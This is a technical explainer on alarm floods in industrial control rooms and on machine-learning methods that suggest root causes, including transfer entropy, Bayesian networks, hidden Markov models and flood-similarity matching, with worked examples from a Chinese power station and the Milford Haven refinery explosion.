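# Machine-learned root-cause suggestions for alarm floods, and what happens when they are wrong or the failure is new

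## Alarm floods and the operator's task

In an oil refinery, chemical plant or power station, a few operators supervise the process from a control room. Computers usually hold temperatures, pressures and flows close to their targets, and an alarm system alerts the operators when something goes wrong and they need to step in. During a serious upset, alarms can arrive faster than anyone can read them, which engineers call an alarm flood. The operator then has a long list of symptoms and little time to find the root cause, the initial fault or disturbance without which the flood would not have occurred.

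Suggestion systems are software that proposes a likely cause of an alarm flood, a remedy or both, and leaves the operator to decide what to do. Some compare the new flood with the plant's recorded alarm history, and others pass it to a language model.

### How a control system raises an alarm

The usual definition of an alarm comes from ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm management standard. An alarm is an audible or visible signal to the operator that equipment has malfunctioned, the process has strayed from its normal range or some other abnormal condition exists, and that the operator needs to respond. *Alarm Management*, a guide to the standard by the consultancy exida, explains each part of the definition. The definition excludes a limit that only triggers a log entry, a message for the maintenance engineer and a notice that a valve has closed in normal running.

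The mechanism is simple. As Wang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems*, describe it, the control system compares a measured value x(t) with a fixed limit L. For a high alarm:

a(t) = 1 if x(t) > L, and a(t) = 0 otherwise.

An alarm occurs when a(t) goes from 0 to 1 and clears when it returns to 0. The system lists both events with a time and a short description. For on/off signals, such as the running state of a pump, a change of state raises the alarm. Wang and colleagues take their examples from a 300-megawatt generating unit at a coal-fired power station in Shandong, China. Its control system reads 24,079 signals every 0.2 seconds, and 1,942 of them have alarms. One of these is the water level in the boiler drum, the vessel in which steam separates from water.

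The international standard *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (IEC 62682, 2022) includes an alarm and event log and an archive among the functions of an alarm system, and allows for outside systems that use the data. Most suggestion systems learn from this alarm log, a time-stamped digital record of alarms and, in many plants, operator actions.

### What the operator has to do

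IEC 62682 models the operator's work as a feedback loop of detecting, diagnosing and responding, which implies that the operator must also check whether the response worked. If the drum level is too high, for example, the operator notices the alarm, compares the water flowing in with the steam flowing out to see which is abnormal, adjusts a valve, and watches the level come down. The operator has to do all this before the process reaches the point at which harm begins.

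Interlocks back up the operator by automatically shutting equipment down when a measurement reaches a safety limit. On the Shandong unit, a drum level of 300 millimetres triggers an emergency shutdown of the whole unit. Interlocks need no diagnosis, but they cover only the conditions their designers chose to guard against. A shutdown also loses production, and stopping equipment abruptly sets off further alarms. The operator has from when a measurement passes its alarm limit until it reaches its interlock limit to respond, and a suggestion is useful only if it arrives within that time.

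### When alarms become a flood

Definitions of an alarm flood are based on how many alarms a person can handle. *Alarm Flood/Alarm Overload*, an entry by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), describes a situation in which more alarms arrive than a single console operator can physically address, but gives no numerical threshold.

The familiar threshold for an alarm flood comes from the ISA-18.2 standard. Wang and colleagues, citing the edition before 2016 and two handbooks, say a flood starts when ten or more alarms occur within ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Because the end threshold is lower than the start threshold, a brief lull does not split one flood into two. The American National Standards Institute's shop now lists the next edition, ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), as historical.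 The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) combined that edition with EEMUA's guidance and put the start at "more than ten" alarms per ten minutes, with the same end threshold of five. The one-alarm difference hardly matters in a control room, but it can change how a program divides a log into floods.

The first edition of IEC 62682, published in 2014, adapted the 2009 edition of ISA-18.2. The second, published in December 2022, incorporated changes from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 that IEC calls minor. The OPC Foundation's *AlarmFlood*, an entry in a communication standard for industrial equipment, sets no threshold and refers readers to IEC 62682 or ISA-18.2 for one.

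EEMUA's guide, Publication 191, is older than either standard. It first appeared in 1999, with new editions in 2007 and 2013, and the fourth is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). Wang and colleagues, citing an edition before the fourth, give the guide's benchmark for average load as no more than 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes.

The usual threshold for an alarm flood, ten alarms in ten minutes per operator, is a convention, and real upsets go far beyond it. One handbook that Wang and colleagues cite calls a flood "serious" only if it has at least 100 alarms in ten minutes, or at least ten alarms in each of ten consecutive ten-minute periods. They also cite a survey of 15 refineries, chemical plants, power stations and similar sites, where alarm rates during upsets peaked at 72 to 625 per ten minutes. At a regional control centre of the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, estimates for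 a thunderstorm reached 20 alarms a second. Most such surveys did not divide the count by the number of operators on duty, so their figures can only be compared roughly with a per-operator threshold.

A count alone can also overstate flooding. In March 2014 the Shandong unit produced between 19 and 342 alarms in every ten-minute period, with an average of 119. By the counting rule it spent the entire month in flood, although nobody would call those 31 days a single upset. Wang and colleagues blame most overloading of this kind on nuisance alarms, meaning alarms that require no response. Anyone collecting floods from a log to train a model has to remove these alarms first.

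### How one disturbance sets off many alarms

In a process plant, the output of one vessel feeds the next, recycle lines carry material back, and automatic controllers link a measurement in one place to a valve in another. A disturbance travels along all of these paths. Wang and colleagues reconstructed a case that occurred at the Shandong unit on the night of 24 January 2014.

At 23:36:07 a high-pressure alarm came in from the main steam line. The operators adjusted the coal feed in the wrong direction, and the pressure kept rising. Because the steam line connects to the boiler drum, the pressure there changed too. The water flowing into the drum and the steam flowing out no longer balanced, and the drum's water level fell almost to its second, more serious low limit. The operators then realised their mistake and reduced the coal by stopping two of the mills that grind it. The steam pressure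 fell steeply and the drum level rose sharply. At 23:49:13 the level reached 300 millimetres, and the interlock shut the unit down. By then the controllers of two feedwater pumps had switched to manual mode because of the abnormal drum level, and the operators had switched several other controllers to manual themselves. In those 13 minutes, 80 different alarms had come in, about one every ten seconds.

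An operator who worked down that list in order of arrival would have had ten seconds for each entry and would have spent most of the time on effects. Correcting an effect leaves its cause in place and can create another problem. Reducing the coal was the right response to high steam pressure, but the operators cut it so abruptly that the drum level rose to the shutdown limit. The first entries don't reliably show the cause either, because the order depends partly on where engineers set the limits and how fast each value changes.

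The case does not show that the flood caused the shutdown. The first wrong move came at the start, when the screen showed little besides the pressure alarm, and that move led to much of the flood. The 80 alarms probably made recovery harder by hiding the two most important values, steam pressure and drum level, among dozens of others that followed from them.

### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

Writers on alarm floods most often cite the accident at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. An electrical storm in the morning disturbed several units, including the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The operators kept the cracker running. The outlet control valve on one of its vessels was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the vessel and could not leave by its normal route. Hours later, hydrocarbons escaped from the pipework of the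 flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and exploded.

In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 different alarms, according to the investigation by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), cited by Wang and colleagues. That is one alarm every 2.3 seconds, so even if the two had divided the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, understand it and decide whether it mattered.

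HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short summary of the case, states that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also reports that the control room displays gave no overview of the process, maintenance of plant and instruments was inadequate, someone had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The alarm flood was therefore one contributor among several, and it began after the false valve reading had already misled the operators for hours. Fewer alarms would have given them a better chance in the final minutes but would not have corrected the valve reading, and software that used the same signals would have started from the same error.

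### What older remedies do, and what they leave

Plants had ways of reducing alarms long before machine learning. The most basic is to delete alarms that nobody needs. When each alarm required its own hardware, a process unit had perhaps 30 to 50. In a modern control system, an engineer can add one with a few keystrokes, and Wang and colleagues cite a plant that went from 150 alarms to 14,000. Plants can systematically review what the operator is supposed to do about each alarm, a process the industry calls rationalisation. Some facilities with more than 15,000 alarms removed over half of them this way.

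Delay timers deal with chattering alarms, which switch on and off rapidly because a noisy measurement hovers near its limit. One alarm on the Shandong unit monitored the spread between the highest and lowest readings of 54 temperature sensors. Noise pushed this value over the limit 105 times in an hour, never for more than two seconds. A timer that raises the alarm only after three seconds beyond the limit would have removed all 105 alarms, but it would also delay a real alarm by three seconds.

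Suppression by operating state removes alarms that make sense in one condition of the plant but not in another. When a feedwater pump at Shandong shut down, its flow fell to zero and set off a low-flow alarm, although the pump had no fault. A rule that disables the alarm while the pump is off prevents this. *Alarm Management* (2022), a facilities engineering bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes the same idea on a larger scale. After a unit trips (shuts down automatically), the software temporarily hides the alarms that any such trip produces and leaves the most relevant ones on the screen.

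These measures work well on the everyday alarm load but less well on floods. ProcessOnline's trade-press article *Alarming discoveries* plots half a year of alarms from a petrochemical plant. The plant averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes, well inside the EEMUA benchmark, but still had occasional floods of more than 100 alarms in ten minutes and quite regular floods of about 20. This is one plant, but there is reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. Rationalisation and timers remove alarms that should not have sounded, whereas many of the alarms in a spreading disturbance are correct. Wang and colleagues say engineers should have merged three superheater temperature alarms in the Shandong flood into one, which would have cut the list from 80 alarms to 78.

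Suppression rules can go further, but someone has to foresee each situation and write a rule for it. Engineers can also hide an alarm that is only a consequence of another, if they already know which alarm leads to which. The shorter list still shows only symptoms, so the operator has to diagnose what started the trouble. A suggestion system tries to support that diagnosis.

### Classifiers, training data and a simulated plant

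Many suggestion systems contain a classifier, a program that has learned to sort cases into groups from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The examples, called training data, are past floods from the alarm log, ideally each with a label that names its cause, such as "feedwater pump failure". During training the program either stores the examples for later comparison or adjusts its internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. For a new flood it then returns the group that fits best. Researchers test the classifier on floods that they kept out of the training data, because a program can score perfectly on examples it has memorised and still fail on new ones. Errors in the labels limit how good the results can be, because the classifier learns any mistakes the engineers made when they judged the causes of past floods.

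Reliable root-cause labels are scarce, because companies seldom publish their alarm logs and the cause of a real flood may stay in dispute long afterwards. Much of the research therefore uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer simulation of a chemical plant. Engineers at the Eastman Chemical Company published it in 1993, having modelled it on a real process and disguised the chemistry. Gases combine in a reactor, a condenser cools what comes out, a separator and a stripping column purify the product, and a compressor sends unreacted gas back to the reactor, so a fault in one place can travel round the loop. The model comes with 20 disturbances, including changes in the feed and sticking valves. Researchers put alarm limits on the simulated measurements, switch on a disturbance and record the alarms that follow. One public data set made this way contains 300 abnormal situations. Because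 the researchers chose the disturbance, they know the root cause for certain, which is rarely true of a real plant. The simulation is also tidier than a real plant, which matters for diagnosis. None of the 20 disturbances is a human error in the middle of an upset, like the wrong turn with the coal feed in Shandong.

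## Root causes and what an alarm log records of them

To test whether something is the root cause of an alarm flood, an engineer asks whether the flood would have happened without it. If a blocked cooling-water pipe overheats a reactor and causes a flood, the root cause is the blockage rather than the high-temperature alarm, because switching off the alarm would leave the reactor just as hot and the later alarms would still come.

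*Suppressing Spurious Causal Chains in Alarm-Triggered Alarm Phenomena* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) divides a plant's variables into three types. Fault variables describe the actual condition of the equipment, and sensors often cannot measure them. Monitored variables are what the sensors do measure, and alarm variables are the on/off signals derived from those measurements. Root causes are fault variables, but an alarm log contains only alarm variables, so a program that works from the log has to infer the cause from its effects.

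How far back to trace a cause is a matter of judgement. The pipe may have blocked because nobody cleaned the strainer, and nobody cleaned it because the plant had cut its maintenance staff. During a flood, it makes sense to stop at the earliest fault that someone can still act on. More than one event can pass the test. In the Shandong flood, much of what followed required both the original rise in steam pressure and the operators' wrong adjustment of the coal feed. A system that returns one cause per flood would have to leave one out.

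### Three things that look like the root cause

An imaginary reactor needs 100 tonnes of cooling water an hour. A strainer in the water pipe begins to clog, and each minute the flow drops by another 5 tonnes an hour. The engineer who configured the low-flow alarm gave it a loose limit of 50 tonnes an hour to avoid nuisance alarms, so it sounds only after ten minutes. The reactor's temperature alarm has a tight limit and sounds after four minutes, and a pressure alarm sounds after six. Meanwhile, a level alarm in the same unit chatters, sounding 30 times.

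The first alarm in this flood is high temperature, but with a flow limit of 90 instead of 50, the same fault would have set off the flow alarm first, after two minutes. Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris (2021) write in *Hidden Markov Model Based Approach for Diagnosing Cause of Alarm Signals* that alarm settings, measurement noise and the size of the fault can change the order of the alarms. Researchers still often look for the beginning of the sequence. *Lag-Specific Transfer Entropy for Root Cause Diagnosis and Delay Estimation* describes diagnosis as finding the first sensor to record an abnormal deviation. This fails when the faulty part has no sensor, but it is safer than taking the first alarm, because the flow reading in the example starts falling at once, long before it reaches any limit.

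The most frequent alarm is the level alarm, which is unrelated to the cooling water. Alarm counts mostly reflect noise. Wang and colleagues cite one handbook that puts chattering alarms at 10–60% of all alarm occurrences, and another that reports an average above 70% across 75 alarm systems.

A label on a similar past flood can also mislead. Suppose the closest match in the log is a flood from last March, which an engineer labelled "temperature controller fault" because the temperature alarm came first. The engineer may have been wrong. Even if the label was correct, today's flood may have a different cause, since a bad controller and a clogged strainer can both overheat the reactor and set off much the same alarms.

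### The claims inside one suggestion

An operator might read on the screen: "Similar to the flood of 12 March. Cause: temperature controller fault. Switch the controller to manual." This message contains three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that today's flood resembles an earlier one, that a faulty controller caused the earlier one, and that switching to manual will work now.

The alarm log can provide evidence that two floods are alike. A program compares their lists of alarms with a similarity measure, but it also needs an estimate of how similar unrelated floods at the same plant usually are. If half of all floods in a unit contain the same 20 alarms, the fact that two floods share those 20 is weak evidence that they are related.

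Identifying the cause of the March flood requires evidence from outside the alarm log. The best evidence is what the maintenance crew found when they opened the equipment. Recordings of the measurements before the first alarm also help, as does a training simulator, where engineers can introduce the suspected fault and see whether the same flood appears.

Predicting that an action will work is harder still, because it requires reason to think that the action changed the outcome in March and would do so again in the plant's current condition. The standby pump may be out for repair today, or the plant may be producing at a higher rate, which leaves less time before an interlock shuts the unit down.

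Errors in these claims compound. Suppose a system finds the right group of past floods 95% of the time, the group's label is correct in 80% of those cases, and the recorded action works in 80% of the floods whose cause is correctly labelled. The whole suggestion is then right in 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 61%, of floods, even though the developers could truthfully report 95% matching accuracy. This slightly understates how often the suggested action helps, because some actions work whatever the cause. For example, an operator can reasonably cut the feed to an overheating reactor before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

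### What the log leaves out

The control system can log several messages for each alarm. *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (Neshastegaran, Norouzifar and Izadi, 2020) lists three: activation, return to normal and the operator's acknowledgement. None of them records the cause, and an acknowledgement shows only that somebody pressed a button. The log also covers only signals that have alarms, which were 8% of the signals at the Shandong unit.

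Faults that an operator catches early leave little trace in the alarm log. Someone who sees the cooling-water flow falling and starts the standby pump within three minutes may prevent any alarm. A collection of floods therefore consists mainly of faults that people missed or could not stop, and a system trained on it has no examples of the best responses. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *LMT* that records can also end early because engineers often stop and examine a system soon after its alarms sound, leaving only a few events to analyze.

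Many actions happen away from the control system. A console operator may radio a colleague in the field, who opens a bypass valve by turning a handwheel. The log then records the pressure returning to normal but not the cause. Antoine Kabre, an engineering manager at the equipment maker PSB Industries, describes how operators reset alarms, restart a sequence or bypass a condition to get production going again, which changes the evidence before technical support arrives. He also says a person standing beside a machine can hear or see things that the control data doesn't include. His company sells remote monitoring, and he gives no figures for how often evidence is lost in these ways.

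The time stamps in an alarm log may not show the order in which the alarms occurred. *MFM-based alarm root-cause analysis and ranking for nuclear power plants* (Song, Reinartz and colleagues, 2023) cites a warning from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, that many alarms are stamped when they reach the control room, not when they occur. Signals that travel by different routes can then arrive in the wrong order. In the Shandong flood, a ten-second difference in transmission would have been enough to swap neighbouring entries. *Advanced Methods for Alarm Monitoring and Alarm Flood Analysis* (Zhou, 2021), which uses logs from a large industrial facility, presents a pattern search that tolerates such swaps. This keeps the search from treating two sequences as different only because entries were swapped, but it also discards some true information about order.

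### Who supplies the labels

Because the alarm log contains no causes, somebody has to add them. Neshastegaran and colleagues take them from operators' logs and incident reports, which often mention the fault behind a set of alarms. Both sources have gaps, because operators write their notes at the end of a difficult shift and plants tend to write full reports only about serious events. An engineer who labels old floods months later may have few other sources.

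Software can reduce the work by grouping similar floods first, so that an engineer names the cause of each group only once. One of the alarm patterns that Zhou extracted came from four separate floods, all attributed to a power failure. Others were associated with a pump lockout or an unusual valve mode. However, naming the wrong cause for a group of four floods would put four wrong examples into the training data.

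The mistake then spreads, because a new flood that resembles the group gets the same label. The operator may copy the suggested cause into the shift notes, and engineers then take the note as confirmation in the next round of labelling. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the problem, because the labels on the test floods come from the same source. Suppose engineers labelled 20 floods "pump failure" when 8 of them came from a clogged strainer. A classifier that answers "pump failure" for all 20 scores 100% against the labels but is right about only 12.

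Maintenance records can break this circle if someone links each repair to the flood that preceded it. It would also help to record how the author of each label arrived at it, because an inspection of the broken part is much stronger evidence than an engineer's reading of the alarm list, and a label copied from a similar flood adds no evidence.

### Why a recorded action may not have helped

Many logs also record what the operator did from the console, but an action may not have been the remedy even if the alarms stopped soon afterwards. Suppose an operator opened a valve at 10:12 and the temperature alarm cleared at 10:15. A field operator may have restarted the cooling pump by hand at 10:11. The automatic controllers may also have been bringing the temperature down already, in which case doing nothing would have worked as well.

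Averaging over many floods may not solve this. Operators save drastic actions, such as stopping a unit, for the worst floods. These floods end badly more often, so a simple count of outcomes can make a good emergency action look harmful and a trivial one look effective. A fair comparison needs floods of similar severity, some in which operators took the action and some in which they did not, and few plants have enough of them. A simulator can supply this comparison if it reproduces the fault well.

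Kabre recommends watching the equipment after a repair. If the abnormal pattern disappears, that is evidence that the repair addressed the cause, and if it continues, the investigation is not finished. This works for faults that recur over weeks, but in a single flood there may be no chance to observe the fault again, and several people usually act at once.

### Inferring direction from timing

Researchers have tried to depend less on labels by working out from the log which alarm leads to which. If high temperature regularly brings on high pressure, a program can draw an arrow from one to the other and follow the arrows back towards the start of the trouble. Most of these methods are based on the idea that a cause helps to predict its effect.

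The economist Clive Granger gave this idea its best-known form. To test whether x causes y, an analyst first predicts y from its own past values, and then again with the past values of x added:

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + … + aₖy(t−k) + error

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + … + aₖy(t−k) + b₁x(t−1) + … + bₖx(t−k) + error

The analyst fits two equations separately, one predicting y from its own past values and the other also using past values of x. If the second equation's error is smaller by more than chance would explain, x is said to "Granger-cause" y. The test shows only whether x helps predict y, not whether x causes it. The usual version also assumes straight-line relationships, which suits continuous measurements better than alarms that are either on or off. Li and colleagues note that when two variables predict each other, as they do in many control loops, it is hard to judge from the test which influence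 is stronger.

Transfer entropy asks the same question without assuming a straight line. For two alarms A and B, its simplest form is:

T(A→B) = Σ p(b⁺, b, a) · log₂ [ p(b⁺ | b, a) / p(b⁺ | b) ]

Here a and b are the present states of alarms A and B, 1 for on and 0 for off, and b⁺ is the state of B a fixed time later. The numerator is the probability of b⁺ given both a and b, and the denominator is its probability given b alone. If knowing a doesn't change the probability of b⁺, the two are equal and the logarithm is zero. The sum covers all eight combinations of a, b and b⁺, each weighted by how often it occurs, and the result is in bits.

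Suppose B is off at the start of every minute and A is on in 10% of them. B has a 50% chance of coming on within the minute if A is on and a 1% chance if A is off. Knowing whether A is on reduces the uncertainty about B from 0.32 bits to 0.17, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 0.15 bits. The analyst repeats the calculation from B to A and draws the arrow in the direction with the clearly higher value.

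Even unrelated alarms give values slightly above zero in a short log. Analysts therefore shuffle one series many times, recalculate each time, and keep an arrow only if the real value exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. *Advanced Alarm Monitoring Based on Alarm Data* (Hu, 2016) adapted transfer entropy to the random delays between related alarms and applied it to simulated signals and 3.5 days of industrial alarm records. The standard calculation assumes that the plant behaves the same way throughout, but that behaviour changes during a flood. Alarms also tend to stay on once they are on, and Li and colleagues warn that this dependence on an alarm's own past can distort the result.

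Duan (2014) explains that ordinary transfer entropy can show that alarm A influences alarm B, but not whether it does so directly or through something in between. Direct transfer entropy adds a possible intermediate alarm, C, to both predictions of B, the one that uses A and the one that doesn't. If A no longer improves the prediction once C is known, the influence runs from A through C to B.

### A hidden common cause

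All these methods can go wrong when two alarms share a cause that the log does not record. *Fault Root Cause Analysis Based on Liang–Kleeman Information Flow and Graphical Lasso* calls the result a spurious causal relationship, in which the variables change together without acting on each other.

Suppose one pump supplies cooling water to a reactor and to the oil cooler of a compressor in another unit, and the pump has no alarm. Whenever it fails, the reactor's temperature alarm (A) sounds after two minutes and the compressor's oil-temperature alarm (B) after five. In 40 failures, B follows A by three minutes every time. Transfer entropy is high from A to B and almost zero from B to A, so the program draws an arrow from the reactor to the compressor. An operator who believes the arrow will concentrate on the reactor, which won't stop the compressor's oil from overheating.

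More data makes this worse, because 400 failures would support the false arrow more firmly than 40. The arrow disappears if the prediction of B includes the pump's state, because A then adds nothing to the prediction. This only works if a sensor records that state, and often no sensor records the root cause.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network combines many such arrows in one diagram. Each alarm or fault is a point, and a table gives its probability for every combination of the points that lead to it. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any set of alarms:

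P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The "parents" of a point are the points with an arrow into it. To diagnose a flood, the program works backwards from the alarms to the faults. Suppose only two faults can overheat a reactor, a feed surge and a cooling failure, and the surge is four times as common. The temperature and low-flow alarms sound together in 80% of cooling failures but in only 10% of surges. If both alarms sound, the odds of a cooling failure are 1 × 0.8 to 4 × 0.1, or two to one, even though cooling failures are rarer.

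Engineers can draw the arrows themselves or have a program learn them from the log. *A novel scoring function based on family transfer entropy* explains that learning them is difficult because an alarm's current state depends on its own history as well as on other variables. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, which are common in process plants. Li and colleagues' program deletes the weakest arrow in each loop until no loops remain. This makes the calculation possible, but when a recycle line carries a disturbance around a loop, the finished diagram omits part of its path.

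Xiao and colleagues measured how often inferred causal links between alarms are right. They simulated alarms from a chemical plant with known causal links and tried to recover the links between 5, 8 or 16 groups of alarms from 500 or 1,000 events. A method that used only time stamps found 29–45% of the true links, and 28–62% of the links it reported were false. A language model asked directly about the causes found fewer of the true links, at most a third. Their own method starts with the links a language model infers from the alarm texts and corrects them using the alarms' timing. It found 61–94% of the true links, and 4–36% of the links it reported were false.

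The comparison favours the combined method somewhat, because the simulation generated alarm times with the same kind of mathematical process the method assumes. Every cause in the simulation was also among the recorded events, so no hidden cause could produce false arrows. If a timing method draws so many false arrows under those conditions, an engineer should check the arrows it draws from a real log before an operator sees them.

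### Using the plant's drawings

One way to check an arrow is to ask whether a disturbance could physically travel along it. Piping and instrumentation diagrams, the engineering drawings of a plant, show which vessel feeds which and which sensor controls which valve. A program can store these connections as a table with a 1 wherever one item can affect another, and reject any arrow that has no path in the table. *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023), a survey, lists knowledge of information and energy flow as a way to eliminate spurious relations. In the shared pump example, the drawings would show no route from the reactor to the compressor's oil, but they would show the water pipe that serves both.

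Neshastegaran and colleagues wrote in 2020 that engineers still often extracted the connections from drawings by hand. Drawings also go out of date when somebody modifies the plant. Piping diagrams generally don't show which motors share an electrical supply, so a power failure, the cause behind one of Zhou's patterns, can set off alarms in units that look unconnected on the diagram. Even when a physical path exists, the drawing shows only that A could affect B, not whether it did this time.

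Song and colleagues go further and diagnose from a model of the plant, without learning from old floods. They describe the plant as connected flows of mass and energy, then convert this description into a diagram with a plus or minus sign on each arrow. The arrow from cooling water to temperature has a minus because less water means a higher temperature, and the arrow from temperature to pressure has a plus because a higher temperature means a higher pressure. The program traces each alarm back to its possible causes and looks for the smallest set of causes that explains as many alarms as possible. It then ranks the candidates, which can include a fault that raised no alarm of its own.

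The program identified the root cause in every scenario the researchers tried on a simulator of a pressurised-water reactor, a common type of nuclear reactor. This is encouraging for new faults, because the method needs no past examples of them. But it does need a complete and correct model of the plant, and keeping that model correct is harder when people have been altering the plant for decades.

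### A case study with hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model represents something that nobody can see directly but that produces visible signs. In Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris's study, the hidden state is the fault and the signs are the alarms. The model has three sets of probabilities: π(i), that the flood begins with fault i; a(i,j), that fault i gives way to fault j at the next alarm; and b(j,k), that fault j produces alarm k. For a sequence of alarms k₀, k₁, k₂ and so on, the probability of the alarms together with a sequence of faults q₀, q₁, q₂ is:

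π(q₀) · b(q₀,k₀) · a(q₀,q₁) · b(q₁,k₁) · a(q₁,q₂) · b(q₂,k₂) · …

The program finds the most probable sequence of faults and reports the fault that occurs most often in it. It can also report a second choice.

The researchers simulated ten faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, at different severities. All ten were stuck valves or faulty gauges, and the researchers left out disturbances that the plant's controllers handled well. An alarm sounded when a measurement moved more than three standard deviations from its normal average. They trained the model on 65 floods and tested it on 42 others, with four or five test floods per fault.

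The model identified the right fault in at least 90% of the test floods once it had more than three alarms, and in over 96% once it had more than 12. Given the complete sequences, it got all 42 right. An older method, which groups floods by how often one alarm directly follows another, got 36 of the 42 right (85.7%). In most of its early mistakes, the model confused faults in the same control loop. For example, it mistook a stuck valve on one feed line for a stuck valve on another, which would have sent an operator who followed the suggestion to the wrong valve.

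These results are good, but 42 floods is a small test. Even if they were a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%. To filter out brief alarms, the researchers counted a measurement as affected only after it had stayed in alarm for 300 seconds. A control room that used the same filter would wait five minutes after the first alarm started before counting it.

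The model also assumes that only one fault occurs at a time, so the fault hardly ever changes within a sequence. If it never changed, the formula would reduce to π(q) multiplied by the b values, and the order of the alarms would not affect the result. The model therefore probably relies mostly on which alarms have occurred, which would make it less sensitive to bad time stamps than a method that depends on exact order.

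The simulation also supplied 65 labels that were certain to be correct, whereas a plant that trained the same model on its own log would have to get its labels from shift notes and incident reports. The model can output only the ten faults on its list, so if a pipe began to leak, it would still give the operator the name of a valve or a gauge.

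## Matching a new flood to past floods

Many suggestion systems look for the past floods that most resemble the new one and show the operator what engineers later learned about them. Researchers call this alarm flood classification, and it assumes that similar floods come from similar faults. Manca and Fay (2024), in *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods*, point out that every method in two recent reviews makes this assumption, although the methods define similarity differently.

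### From the log to a suggestion

Matching starts with cleaning the alarm log and dividing it into floods. In *Advanced Machine Learning-based Alarm Flood Monitoring Using Alarm Data*, Seyed Alinezhad (2023) first suppresses chattering alarms, for example by merging repeats into one alarm, then slides a ten-minute window along the log and identifies floods by the usual alarm count. Manca and Fay instead divide the log at unusually long gaps between alarms. The choice matters because dividing the log in the wrong place splits one upset into two floods or joins two upsets into a flood that resembles neither.

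Next, the program turns each flood into a list of numbers, calculates the distance between every pair of floods and puts close ones in the same group. Nobody knows in advance how many groups there should be. Seyed Alinezhad tries several numbers and keeps the one with the best average silhouette score. For a single flood, the score is:

s = (m − a) / max(m, a)

Here a is the flood's average distance to the other floods in its group, and m is its average distance to the floods in the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and m is 0.6, the score is 0.67. A score near 1 means the flood clearly belongs in the group the program put it in.

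An engineer then assigns a cause to each group. In Seyed Alinezhad's method, the engineer reads and labels only the most typical flood in a group, and the program applies that label to all the others, which assumes that each group has exactly one root cause. Neshastegaran and colleagues instead sort the floods by fault first, then look for patterns within each fault. Their groups therefore match causes if the written reports are correct, but a flood without a report can't be grouped.

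When a new flood begins, the program converts it in the same way and compares it with the stored ones. The simplest method is to return the label of the closest past flood, the "nearest neighbour", so a single mislabelled flood in the log can produce a wrong suggestion. Other programs compare the new flood with a template for each class or train a classifier on all the stored floods. Most also have a threshold so that they can report when nothing in the log is close enough.

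*Development of Data-Driven Methods for Alarm Flood Monitoring and Analysis* (Parvez, 2023) describes a program that returns a ranked list of similar past floods instead of one answer. To save time, the program discards past floods that come from unrelated plant units or share too few alarms with the new flood, and compares only the rest in detail. In an example from an oil refinery, 11 past floods were left when the new flood began, and the program updated their ranking as more alarms arrived. The list lets the operator see when several past floods fit about equally well.

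The last step is to show the cause and any remedy stored with the matching class. The experiments below test only whether a program finds the right class.

### Sets, sequences and series

Programs can represent a flood in three ways. One is an alarm set, which lists the alarms that sounded at least once. It leaves out their order, timing and duration, and how often they came back. Bad time stamps therefore don't affect it, but a slow leak and a sudden rupture of the same pipe may produce identical sets.

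An alarm sequence lists alarms in the order they sounded, usually with the time of each. It normally leaves out when the alarms cleared, so an alarm that lasted five seconds looks the same as one that lasted an hour.

An alarm series has a row for each alarm, with a 1 at each sample when the alarm was on and a 0 when it was off. Of the three representations, it preserves the most information, but it loses whatever happens between samples, and none of the three records how far a measurement went past its limit. Lucke, Chioua and colleagues (2019), in *Advances in alarm data analysis with a practical application to online alarm*, distinguished sequences from series and found that all earlier systems for helping operators during a flood had used sequences. In more recent work on comparing on-off records, *A Selective Temporal Hamming distance to find patterns in state transition event* (2025)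 adapts the Hamming distance, which in its basic form counts the positions at which two records differ.

### One new flood and two old ones

Suppose the log contains two past floods, A-B-C-D and B-E-F, where each letter is an alarm. The new flood is B-A-D-G.

The Jaccard similarity compares them as sets. It divides the number of alarms that two floods share by the number that occur in either:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

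The new flood shares alarms A, B and D with the first past flood. The two contain five different alarms between them, so their similarity is 3/5. The new flood shares only B with the past flood B-E-F, and those two contain six different alarms between them, so their similarity is 1/6. The first past flood is therefore the better match.

The Smith-Waterman algorithm compares the floods as sequences. Biologists developed it to find similar stretches in proteins and DNA. It writes one sequence above the other, allows gaps in either, and looks for the stretch with the highest total score. In this example a match scores 2, and a mismatch or a gap costs 1. The program fills in a table in which H(i, j) is the best score of any stretch that ends at alarm i of one flood and alarm j of the other:

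H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(i, j), H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1 }

Here s(i, j) is 2 if the two alarms are the same and −1 if they differ. The zero lets the program drop a poor beginning and start again. For the first past flood (rows) and the new flood (columns), the table is:

| | B | A | D | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
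| **D** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

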